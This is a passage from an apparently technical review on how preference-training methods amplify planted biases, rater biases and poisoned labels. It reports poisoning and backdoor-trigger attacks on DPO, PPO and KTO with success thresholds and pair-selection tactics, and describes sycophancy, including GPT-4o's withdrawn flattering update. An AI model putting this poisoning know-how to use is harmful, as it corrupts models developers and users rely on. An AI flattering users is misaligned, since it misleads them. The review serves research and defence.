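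The change from 10% to 90% is more informative. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points under imitation, 1.5 under KTO and 0.6 under DPO, the opposite of what we would expect if contrastive objectives amplified bias more. Nearly all of that difference comes from the "no answer" dataset. Without it, all three methods lose about a third of a point on average, although imitation's average includes a large gain and a large loss that mostly offset each other.

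Imitation behaved as expected on the "no answer" data, since a model that faithfully copied the chosen answers would decline to answer about nine times in ten. DPO lost only 2.5 points, which is more surprising because labels that consistently favour "no answer" should push it at least as far towards declining as imitation.

The methods probably differed because they trained the models with unequal strength. Imitation ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO had one pass at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and KTO one at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Shuieh and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, but with the pattern in 10% of pairs, DPO and KTO scored 30% or 31% on all four document datasets, as we'd expect if training had barely changed the models. KTO's scores weren't always so stable. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 29.7% to 6.9% on the "no answer" data.

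The bigger limitation is that the researchers measured accuracy, not how often the models used the cue. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. The word and date cues changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points under every method, but the models could have ignored the cues or used them in every answer. We therefore can't determine from this experiment how much the bias shifted under any of the three methods.

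### A keyword that travels with quality

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) counted how often the planted feature appeared. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers.

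When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time, so its labels favoured the keyword only because the good answers contained it. Twenty people also judged 1,000 prompts, and their labels showed the same pattern. In 36% of cases, only their favourite answer had the keyword, and in 1.3% only their least favourite did.

| Answers | Share containing "AI" |
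|---|---|
| Starting model | 19% |
| Chosen answers | 44% |
| Rejected answers | 3% |
| Best-of-16, using a reward model trained on these labels | 60% |
| After PPO with the same reward model | 100% |
| After DPO | 100% |

Models trained with PPO and DPO used the keyword "AI" more than twice as often as it appeared in the chosen answers, so both methods clearly amplified the bias. They also learned the preference for the keyword about equally well. Given two similar answers, the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the scores implied by DPO's log-ratios. Training the language model directly on rejected answers gave it no stronger a preference than the separate reward model had.

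These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because optimisation strength was not matched. β was 0.001 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and both methods reached the 100% ceiling, which would hide any difference between them. Best-of-16 applies much weaker optimisation. Its KL divergence is at most 1.84, and it can only pick from answers that the starting model already writes.

No one trained a model on the best-of-16 answers either. A model that imitated them perfectly would use the keyword 60% of the time, compared with 44% for one that imitated GPT-4.1's own picks.

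Because the keyword was correlated with answer quality, part of the increase came from favoring better answers. Hahm and colleagues tested this by weakening the correlation. When the "AI" answers were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 raised the keyword rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were about as good as the others, the rate didn't rise.

The strong link also gives us a rare chance to check the earlier best-of-N formula. In a version without the "can you" trigger, the model used the keyword in 45.4% of answers. The table compares the measured rates with the rates expected if best-of-N always selected an "AI" answer when one was available.

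| Answers drawn | Measured | Keyword always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99% |
| 16 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The same procedure with Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate from 24.4% to 78.2% with 16 draws. Best-of-N also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexist claims, expressions of self-preservation and promotion of Coca-Cola.

### The same labels in a model without the flaw

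In those experiments, the flaw was in the starting model as well as in the labels. To separate the two, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary chat data and confirmed that the models' better answers didn't mention AI more often. They then ran PPO on both, using reward models trained on the tampered preference data.

At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The researchers call this amplification, which is reasonable compared with the starting model. By the definition used here, it is a bias shift of 11 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama but not amplification, because both rates stayed below the 44% of chosen answers that contained the keyword.

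This is the better test of what biased labels do by themselves, but it covered only PPO. The effect was far smaller than in the main experiment. Imitating the same chosen answers would pull both models towards 44%, so at these checkpoints imitation might have produced the keyword more often than reward-model RL did. DPO could have produced any keyword rate, because another model wrote the pairs.

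The reverse test kept the flawed model and replaced the biased reward model with four public ones. When two answers had similar content, the public models scored the one without "AI" higher 70% to 87% of the time. Best-of-N still raised the keyword rate with all four, because the flawed model's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a general version of this. Best-of-N makes a fault more common if the model's higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, with a stronger effect at larger N, and rarer if those answers are less likely to have it. The result depends on how scores and faults correlate in that particular model's answers, so a reward model that passes a test on matched pairs can still select for a bias.

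Africa and Mani also trained models on selected answers, which Hahm and colleagues did not do. They gave seven open models one of four faults, then used seven methods to train each model to be consistent with itself. Two of the methods trained the model to imitate whichever of its own answers scored highest, and none trained it against a rejected answer. Reliance on an irrelevant cue in restaurant reviews stayed about the same, but sycophancy rose more often than it fell under all seven methods. The fault came from the model, not from any rater, so this shows only that imitation can strengthen an existing bias.

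### How few biased pairs are enough

Hahm and colleagues also mixed their biased pairs into Anthropic's ordinary dialogue data. When 5% of the pairs had the keyword only in the chosen answer, best-of-N amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the fully tampered dataset.

*From Lists to Emojis* describes a reward model that learned a bias from far less planted data. The researchers deleted every UltraFeedback example that contained the format they were testing, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in that format, with the formatted version as the chosen answer.

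| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers lists | Reward model prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The first addition, only about 100 pairs, was enough to produce the bias partly because the test favoured it so strongly. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so the reward model could learn only a format preference from them. The filtering had also removed every pair in which a plain answer beat a formatted one. Labels that contradict a bias dilute it, but even many other pairs have little effect. In ordinary data, where lists win some comparisons and lose others, 100 pairs would probably matter much less.

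The researchers then used a reward model with both biases to train a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text. The table includes its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers to a set of instructions.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
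| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

All three runs used the same biased reward model, so this is one of the few experiments that allow a rough comparison of bias per unit of quality. For each point of win rate gained, one round of DPO increased list use by 1.6 points and PPO increased it by 1.1. Bold text use increased by 0.3 points with DPO and 1.2 with PPO, so neither method was consistently more biased for the same gain in win rate.

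Win rate is also a suspect measure of quality. In pairs that differed only in format, GPT-4 preferred bold text 89.5% of the time and lists 75.8%. Adjusting for length doesn't remove that preference, so some of the gain in win rate probably reflects the planted formatting rather than better answers.

The reward model may matter as much as the training method. Another team trained a PPO model from the same starting point with a different reward model. That model used bold text in 7.9% of answers but lists in 57.4%.

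Best-of-N had a surprisingly small effect in this study. Using the reward model with both biases to pick the best of 256 answers from the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the scores had depended on format alone, nearly every selected answer would have had both. The bonus for format must therefore have been small compared with the other differences in score, as in the earlier case where quality followed a bell curve. The keyword rose much faster in *Alignment Tampering* because it came with large differences in quality. Neither study trained a model on the selected answers.

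### Defences that also gave up quality

Hahm and colleagues tried two kinds of defence, and neither removed the keyword without losing much of the improvement in quality. In one, they collected new labels on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and ran PPO again from the starting model.

The first three rounds hardly helped, but by the fifth the keyword was spreading much more slowly. The latest models mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the keyword in both answers and gave the reward model no information about it. The share of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen answer fell from 41% to 17%. But the win rate also rose more slowly, because the reward model had been getting much of its information about quality from pairs of that kind.

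The other defence was to build a more robust reward model. The researchers tested three designs with PPO:

| Reward model | How it works | Highest keyword rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Discards information that doesn't help predict the label | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | Adds pairs that use answers to other prompts as rejected answers | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | Averages the parameters of several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |

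InfoRM can't discard the keyword, because the keyword helps predict the label. Averaging reward models, as WARM does, doesn't help if they have all learned the same bias. Between similar answers, WARM preferred the one with "AI" 96.8% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary reward model. InfoRM and RRM kept keyword rates lower, but mostly by improving the model less. With best-of-N, keyword rates and win rates rose almost identically under all three methods.

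The researchers also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's answers split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. This test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the flawed model and 2 of 200 for a normal one. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger phrase, so the test is more useful for detecting a flawed model than for identifying which prompts contain the trigger.

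### When imitation learns a feature and DPO misses it

The spread of a planted feature can be informative even when the feature is harmless. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) wanted a model to describe people in various jobs in a gender-balanced way, using at least one word such as "ambitious" or "confident" and at least one such as "caring" or "loyal". The labels were unbiased because every chosen sentence met this goal and no rejected sentence did.

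Mahesh trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 750 balanced sentences and another on 750 pairs with DPO. The imitation-trained model met the requirement 99.87% of the time, while the DPO model met it about 4.5% of the time. Two thirds of the DPO model's sentences contained neither kind of word.

Mahesh argues that preference labels can't express a requirement to include two things at once because they only rank answers. That is too strong, since a pair can rank a sentence with both words above a sentence with one. The example pair suggests a simpler reason. The chosen sentence began "ambitious and caring" and the rejected one "ambitious and driven". The shared word largely cancels out, so DPO trains the model to prefer "caring" to "driven" but does little to encourage "ambitious". If the rejected sentences all contained one kind of word, nothing in the data discouraged sentences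 with neither.

DPO also used a quarter of the learning rate that imitation did, and Mahesh describes no imitation stage before it. Imitation's training sentences were also easy to learn, because a program had generated them from 18 templates.

Even so, the result shows that imitation can almost completely copy a feature that every chosen answer shares, even one that the model would rarely produce by itself. If the shared feature had been flattery, 99.87% would have been the worst outcome in the experiment. By contrast, in the earlier test with section headings, DPO overshot the chosen answers 27-fold. Which method spreads a planted feature further depends heavily on what the rejected answers contain and how hard each method trains.

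### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies trains every method on the same biased labels and compares the results at the same gain in quality. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute with a small open model.

The planted feature, such as the closing line "I hope this helps", should be easy to count and have no effect on quality. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to add the line to half its answers, good and bad alike. This model would then write both answers in every pair, because using different models for the chosen and rejected answers would introduce other differences in style, as Curci and colleagues showed.

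A large reward model could replace the raters. It would score each answer for quality, add 0.41 points if the closing line was present (the same 60% lean as in the flattery example), and draw the label at random from the Bradley–Terry model. The same reward model, without the bonus, would measure the quality of the trained models, so the planted bias would not affect the evaluation.

DPO, IPO, KTO, imitation of the chosen answers, imitation of best-of-N, and PPO would all train on these labels. The last two would share a reward model trained on the same pairs. Each method would also need a run on labels without the bonus, because training can change how often a model uses a phrase for reasons unrelated to the bonus.

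One run per method wouldn't be enough. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO had a higher win rate than reward-model RL at small KL divergences, but DPO's win rate then peaked and fell, while reward-model RL's kept rising over the range tested. A comparison of single checkpoints could therefore have favored either method. The experiment should vary β, N and the length of training, and plot the share of answers with the closing line against true quality for each method.

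By the earlier calculations, when 75% of answers are good, a biased feature with a 60% lean should appear in 62.5% of answers after imitation of best-of-2 and 58% after DPO. To detect a gap that small reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,900 test answers per model and several training runs with different random seeds. If contrast itself magnifies bias, contrastive methods should produce the feature more often than imitation at every level of quality. All the methods should instead produce it at similar rates, which rise as training gets stronger, if optimisation strength is responsible.

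To isolate the effect of the rejected answers, researchers could also keep the chosen answers fixed and swap in rejected answers of the same quality that contain the closing line more or less often. Imitating the chosen answers would produce the same model each time, so any change in the DPO model would have to come from the contrast with the rejected answers.

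## How do the methods respond to poisoned labels?

The planted keywords and formats represented unintentional rater mistakes. Someone who poisons labels chooses which pairs to alter and can make every altered label bias training in the same direction, which random flips don't do.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use an exact formula for the effect of one flip in the log-linear model. DPO's step on a pair is β·w·[φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]. If someone swaps the labels, it becomes −β·(1 − w)·[φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]. The two steps differ by

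β · [ φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ]

This difference doesn't depend on w, so it stays the same throughout training. It is small when the two answers are alike and large when they are very different, so the harm from a flipped label depends on the pair.

The same subtraction for imitation gives φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻), without the factor of β. When the model wrote both answers, DPO's average first step is also β times imitation's. At the start of training, a flipped label therefore does the same damage to both methods on average, relative to the size of their average steps.

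Developers can calculate the size of this difference for every pair without knowing which labels are poisoned. Yang and colleagues propose discarding the K pairs with the largest values, where K is the maximum number of pairs an attacker could have altered. In their experiments, discarding these pairs helped most when the flips were concentrated among them, but it also removes honest data. Their general error bound doesn't prove that trimming helps. For plain DPO, K flips can shift the average step by at most the sum of the K largest values divided by the number of pairs, and the bound for the trimmed version contains that same quantity plus two more terms.

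### Hidden triggers and general damage

Some attacks aim to make a model worse in general. Others plant a *trigger*, a phrase that causes bad behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal. Planting a trigger takes far fewer poisoned labels because the labels from honest raters don't contradict it.

Without a trigger, the response the honest majority prefers still wins as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random. But if only the attacker's prompts contain the trigger phrase, the attacker can poison every label on those prompts, even if they make up just 0.5% of the data. For a model that recognises the phrase, the raters are then effectively unanimous, so DPO's optimum is to choose the attacker's preferred response 100% of the time, whatever the value of β.

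Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues measured both kinds of damage in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in June 2024). They reversed labels in 42,537 pairs of Anthropic's harmlessness data and trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers to prompts with the trigger were after five passes over the data.

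| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs selected for their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data (about 212 pairs) did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. The effect was weaker in other conditions. After two passes, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09. With Mistral, the effect was small at 0.5% but large at 1%.

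Without a trigger, an attack had to poison about 25% of the labels to do serious damage, even with selected pairs. That had about the same effect as reversing 50% of the labels at random, which leaves no information in them, so the attack may have done little more than cancel the safety training.

Selecting the pairs also required access to a copy of the model trained on clean data. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, though the latter two shared some.

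### Is DPO easier to poison than reward-model RL?

Pathmanathan and colleagues judged PPO harder to poison because Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had earlier needed to poison at least 4% of the data to plant a trigger in a PPO-trained model. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, which used randomly chosen pairs, and they acknowledge that DPO also needed 4% to 5% when pairs were chosen at random. Rando and Tramèr had tried selecting pairs, which didn't help against PPO, but their criterion was different from the one used against DPO. The comparison of 0.5% with 4% is therefore between an attack tailored to DPO and one that wasn't tailored to PPO.

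Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and reward-model RL more evenly in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning randomly chosen pairs from the same preference dataset for both. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs made the DPO model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself.

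The trigger survived PPO in larger models when the researchers had also poisoned the earlier supervised training. It did not survive in the 1.7B model, even with both the supervised training and 10% of the reward model's pairs poisoned.

This is probably because DPO trains directly on the harmful answer, while PPO can reinforce only what the model writes. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests rarely writes a harmful answer, so a corrupted reward model has little to reward. Poisoned supervised training gives PPO harmful answers to reinforce.

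Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and Pathmanathan and colleagues had found that triggers are easier to implant at a smaller β. Sanderson and colleagues also updated all of the model's parameters under DPO but only small added matrices under PPO. These differences may account for some of the gap between the two methods.

A theoretical comparison points the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds invented pairs to n honest ones until the trained model nearly matches a chosen target. They assume linear rewards and log-linear language models. The attacker knows the data, the reference model and the training method, and can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. For DPO, the attacker needs at least

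(λ / 0.28) · (D − r)² − n

added pairs. D is the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, r is how far the result may miss the target, and λ is the weight on an extra penalty for moving the parameters. Nika and colleagues compare this with an upper bound for reward-model RL. They conclude that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves further from the reference model.

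The protection depends on the λ penalty, which ordinary DPO lacks. With λ at zero, the bound is −n, which is no limit. Even with λ at 1 and as many honest pairs as Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the bound stays below zero until D − r exceeds about 109, a very large distance in a model whose feature vectors have length at most 1. The theorem also covers only added pairs, and Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments, but it gives little reason to expect DPO to be safer in practice.

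### How much does the contrastive loss matter?

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with five contrastive losses on data meant to make it less helpful or less harmless when a trigger appeared. The table shows changes in points out of 100, compared with a model trained on clean data.

| Loss | Fall in helpfulness, with trigger | Change in helpfulness, no trigger | Fall in harmlessness, with trigger |
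|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Robust DPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 9.0 | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient method and suggest that it overfits less than DPO. This fits the theory, because IPO's target stays finite even when the labels are unanimous. But IPO's helpfulness also changed the most when the trigger was absent, so its advantage is smaller than the trigger results alone suggest.

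Robust DPO, which corrects only for randomly flipped labels, offered little protection. SLiC-HF adds an imitation term for the chosen answer to SLiC's contrastive loss, and its results were close to DPO's. Adding the imitation term therefore didn't prevent the attack or make it much worse.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of loss. Fu and colleagues also used DPO to train 22 models on UltraFeedback with 5% of the data poisoned. The average fall across four qualities ranged from 13 to 33 points, depending on the model. For the five losses, the average of the two falls ranged only from 23 to 30 points. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

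Attackers can also poison labels through ordinary user feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, to make it accept a false claim about a made-up animal. In multiple-choice tests, KTO raised the model's rate of picking the claim from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attack.

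With DPO on the same data, the figure was 11%. Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable, but these numbers are far apart. The gap didn't appear on open-ended questions, where DPO produced the false claim 5% of the time. KTO models trained on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, went back to their original answers. Because KTO and DPO need different settings, one DPO configuration can't show which loss is more vulnerable.

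In further KTO experiments with false financial news, the poisoning's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 honest ones raised how often the model picked the false story from 34% to 73%. Honest votes on other subjects did little to contradict the false story, much as ordinary labels do little to contradict a trigger.

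### What imitation exposes

An attacker who alters only the rejected answers can redirect DPO but can't affect a model that imitates the chosen ones. However, the imitating model copies a poisoned chosen answer directly, with no rejected answer to compare it with.

Fu and colleagues tested this by inserting the name of a company, a politician or a political issue into some of the chosen answers. They compared poisoning the supervised stage, where the model imitates chosen answers, with poisoning the DPO stage. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often the model mentioned the name when the trigger appeared, averaged over four names.

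| Model | Poisoned imitation | Poisoned DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7 | 81.9 |

Imitation makes every word of the chosen answer more likely, including the inserted name. DPO can lower its loss by using any of the differences between the two answers, and the name is only one of them. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the DPO runs started from models already trained to imitate the clean chosen answers. DPO also used batches twice as large, so it made fewer updates in its one pass over the data.

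Sanderson and colleagues' supervised stage was also easy to poison. They replaced refusals with harmful answers in 90 examples, which were 2% of the refusal examples and about 0.4% of all the supervised data, and a trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. DPO needed roughly 640 flipped pairs for a similar result. But the poisoned supervised examples showed outright compliance with harmful requests, while the flips only swapped existing answers, and the supervised stage used ten times DPO's learning rate.

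Training afterwards with DPO or PPO on clean preference data reduced the trigger's success to almost zero. However, the earlier poisoning still made later poisoning more effective, so clean training had suppressed the behaviour without fully removing it. A developer who tests the model only after clean training could miss the remaining risk.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is less exposed to this kind of attack because it trains the model on its own answers. An attacker who controls only the preference labels has to corrupt the reward model and then wait for the language model to write something harmful. None of the four experiments described here trained a model this way, but the best-of-N formula can be used to estimate the effect. If the model writes a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the corrupted reward model always prefers it, best-of-4 selects a harmful answer for only 0.4%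 of prompts. If the model copies the selected answers perfectly and developers repeat the process with the same reward model, the share reaches 6% after three rounds and 98% after six.

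## What happens with real rater biases such as length and flattery?

Honest raters can also push a model steadily in one direction, because they tend to favour longer answers, familiar wording and answers that agree with the user. Nobody planted these biases, so researchers have to estimate how strong they are as well as how training affects them. Some of the features raters favour may also make answers better.

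### From a rater's lean to a flattering model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one kind of flattery, endorsing a user's false belief. In one of its examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A model can endorse this belief by answering yes or correct it by answering no.

They begin with a fixed reward model and work out when reinforcement learning against it makes agreeing answers more common. Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so the formulas below are converted to the convention used so far. The optimum is still proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Subtracting the average of A under the reference model from its average under the trained model gives

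change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β), and the averages behind both Z and the covariance run over the reference model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the reference model's share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier flattery example with β at 0.1, p is 0.5, m₁ is 57.7, m₀ is 1 and Z is 29.3. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises by 48.3 points to 98.3%, which matches the earlier result.

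The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the reference model rarely agrees with false claims. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge largely escapes the effect, but this is true only when optimisation is mild. With the same reward and β at 0.1, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 37% of the time.

Best-of-N has a matching condition. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The change in the share of agreeing answers is therefore

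N · Cov( A, U^(N−1) )

The same algebra applies to imitating pair winners, a case Shapira and colleagues don't discuss. If w(y) is an answer's average chance of winning, one round of imitation multiplies that answer's probability by 2w(y), so the mean of A changes by 2 · Cov(A, w).

| Method | Change in the share of agreeing answers | In the flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model RL or DPO, β = 0.1 | Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z | +48.3 points |
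| Imitation of best-of-4 | 4 · Cov(A, U³) | +43.75 points |
| Imitation of pair winners | 2 · Cov(A, w) | +5 points |

Each method multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score, so all three usually shift the model in the same direction. The size of the shift depends on how steeply that factor grows. This describes where training ends up if the model wrote both answers in every pair.

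Shapira and colleagues call any increase over the reference model amplification, but in the terms used here it is a bias shift.

### Where the reward for agreement comes from

The next step links the reward to the raters. Only *mixed pairs*, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can teach a reward model to score one kind above the other. Let P be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. The *mixed-pair statistic* is the average of

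log [ P / (1 − P) ]

over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, this equals the average lead that the reward model gives to agreeing answers. A uniform 60% lean gives 0.405 points, as before.

The average log-odds of raters picking the agreeing answer can be negative even when they pick it in most mixed pairs, or vice versa. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs (those where only one answer agrees with the user), but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be dangerous. Overall, they pick it in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds in the dangerous pairs are log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, which brings the average across all mixed pairs down to −0.09, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average.

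As Shapira and colleagues point out, the average score predicts the result only under weak optimisation. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above about 10, and then by less than a tenth of a point. With β at 0.1, agreement rises from 50% to 98%, because training drops the dangerous answers and concentrates on the agreeing answers that scored well. At the values of β that developers normally use, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average score.

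Real raters don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of a poor fit. If every preference probability lies between 10% and 90%, an average fitting error of 2 percentage points can reduce the reward's lead by at most 0.22 points. A 0.405-point lead would stay positive, but the theorem no longer guarantees this once the error reaches about 4 percentage points.

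This bias favours whichever side the user takes. Raters who like agreement may favour one answer when the user thinks a policy works and the opposite answer when the user thinks it fails, so balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues cite as evidence a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

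Raters may simply be choosing answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person shares any misconception in the prompt. They did not test this, but developers could by having the prompt's author and someone else label the same pairs of answers.

### How often rewards favour agreement

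Shapira and colleagues measured how much real reward models lean toward agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a model different instructions, then scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters trained on human comparisons.

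On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar across the reward models, from the smallest to the largest. It was slightly higher when the user had asked "Are you sure?" than when the user had suggested an answer.

Style may explain some of this. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions to agree could also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and they did not control for length. On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, correcting answers scored at least as high on average, so the same reward models usually discouraged flattery.

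The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreeing answers earned higher rewards, and ran best-of-N with a supervised version of Llama 3. As N grew, flattery became more common on the prompts where rewards favoured agreement and less common on the others. Because a different model had written the answers used to sort the prompts, this pattern seems to come more from the reward model and the question than from one model's writing style. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model also flattered more than the supervised version across all the prompts.

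The researchers didn't train a model on the best-of-N picks or test DPO. The closest comparison of imitation and DPO for flattery is still by Blank and colleagues, who didn't match the two methods for quality gain.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

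OpenAI trains these models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data, changes to memory and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

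The covariance condition shows how a modest reweighting could do this. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and the user ratings add 0.6. With weights of 80% and 20%, a flattering answer loses 0.04 points overall, and with weights of 70% and 30% it gains 0.04. If the reference model flatters half the time and β is 0.1, that change in weights raises the share of flattering answers from 40% to 60%. With β at 0.01, the share rises from 2% to 98%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights or its rates of flattery.

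OpenAI's checks also had the same bias. Users in small trials liked the new model, and offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because of the positive response from users.

This case is good evidence that ordinary user feedback can make a widely used model more sycophantic, and that changing the rewards can matter a lot even when the general training method stays the same. It provides little evidence about which objective is safer, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described no model that learned from the same thumbs-up ratings by imitation or DPO. A developer could use thumbs-up data just as well for imitation, by fine-tuning on the answers users liked, which would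 include flattering ones.

### Length

People often pick the longer of two answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found this bias in Anthropic's dialogue data and a stronger one in GPT-4. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often still picked the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one. Replacing human raters with an AI model can therefore strengthen the bias before training starts.

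In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured how DPO responds to a slight preference for longer answers in its training data. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the dialogues, compared with 75.7 for rejected ones, and 37.9 compared with 35.2 in the summaries. The gap in the dialogues was about a twentieth of the standard deviation in length, yet the DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still at smaller β.

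This is amplification by any definition, but it can happen without any special effect of contrast. Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and raters add a small bonus of c points per token. The chosen answers are then about c·s² tokens longer than the rejected ones. Reward-model RL and DPO multiply each answer's probability by e^(c·length/β), which shifts the whole curve up by c·s²/β tokens, or that gap divided by β. Imitating the chosen answers shifts the curve up by half the gap.

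The table applies this to Park and colleagues' two datasets, as if the reference model had written all the answers.

| Predicted average length | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 78 | 37 |
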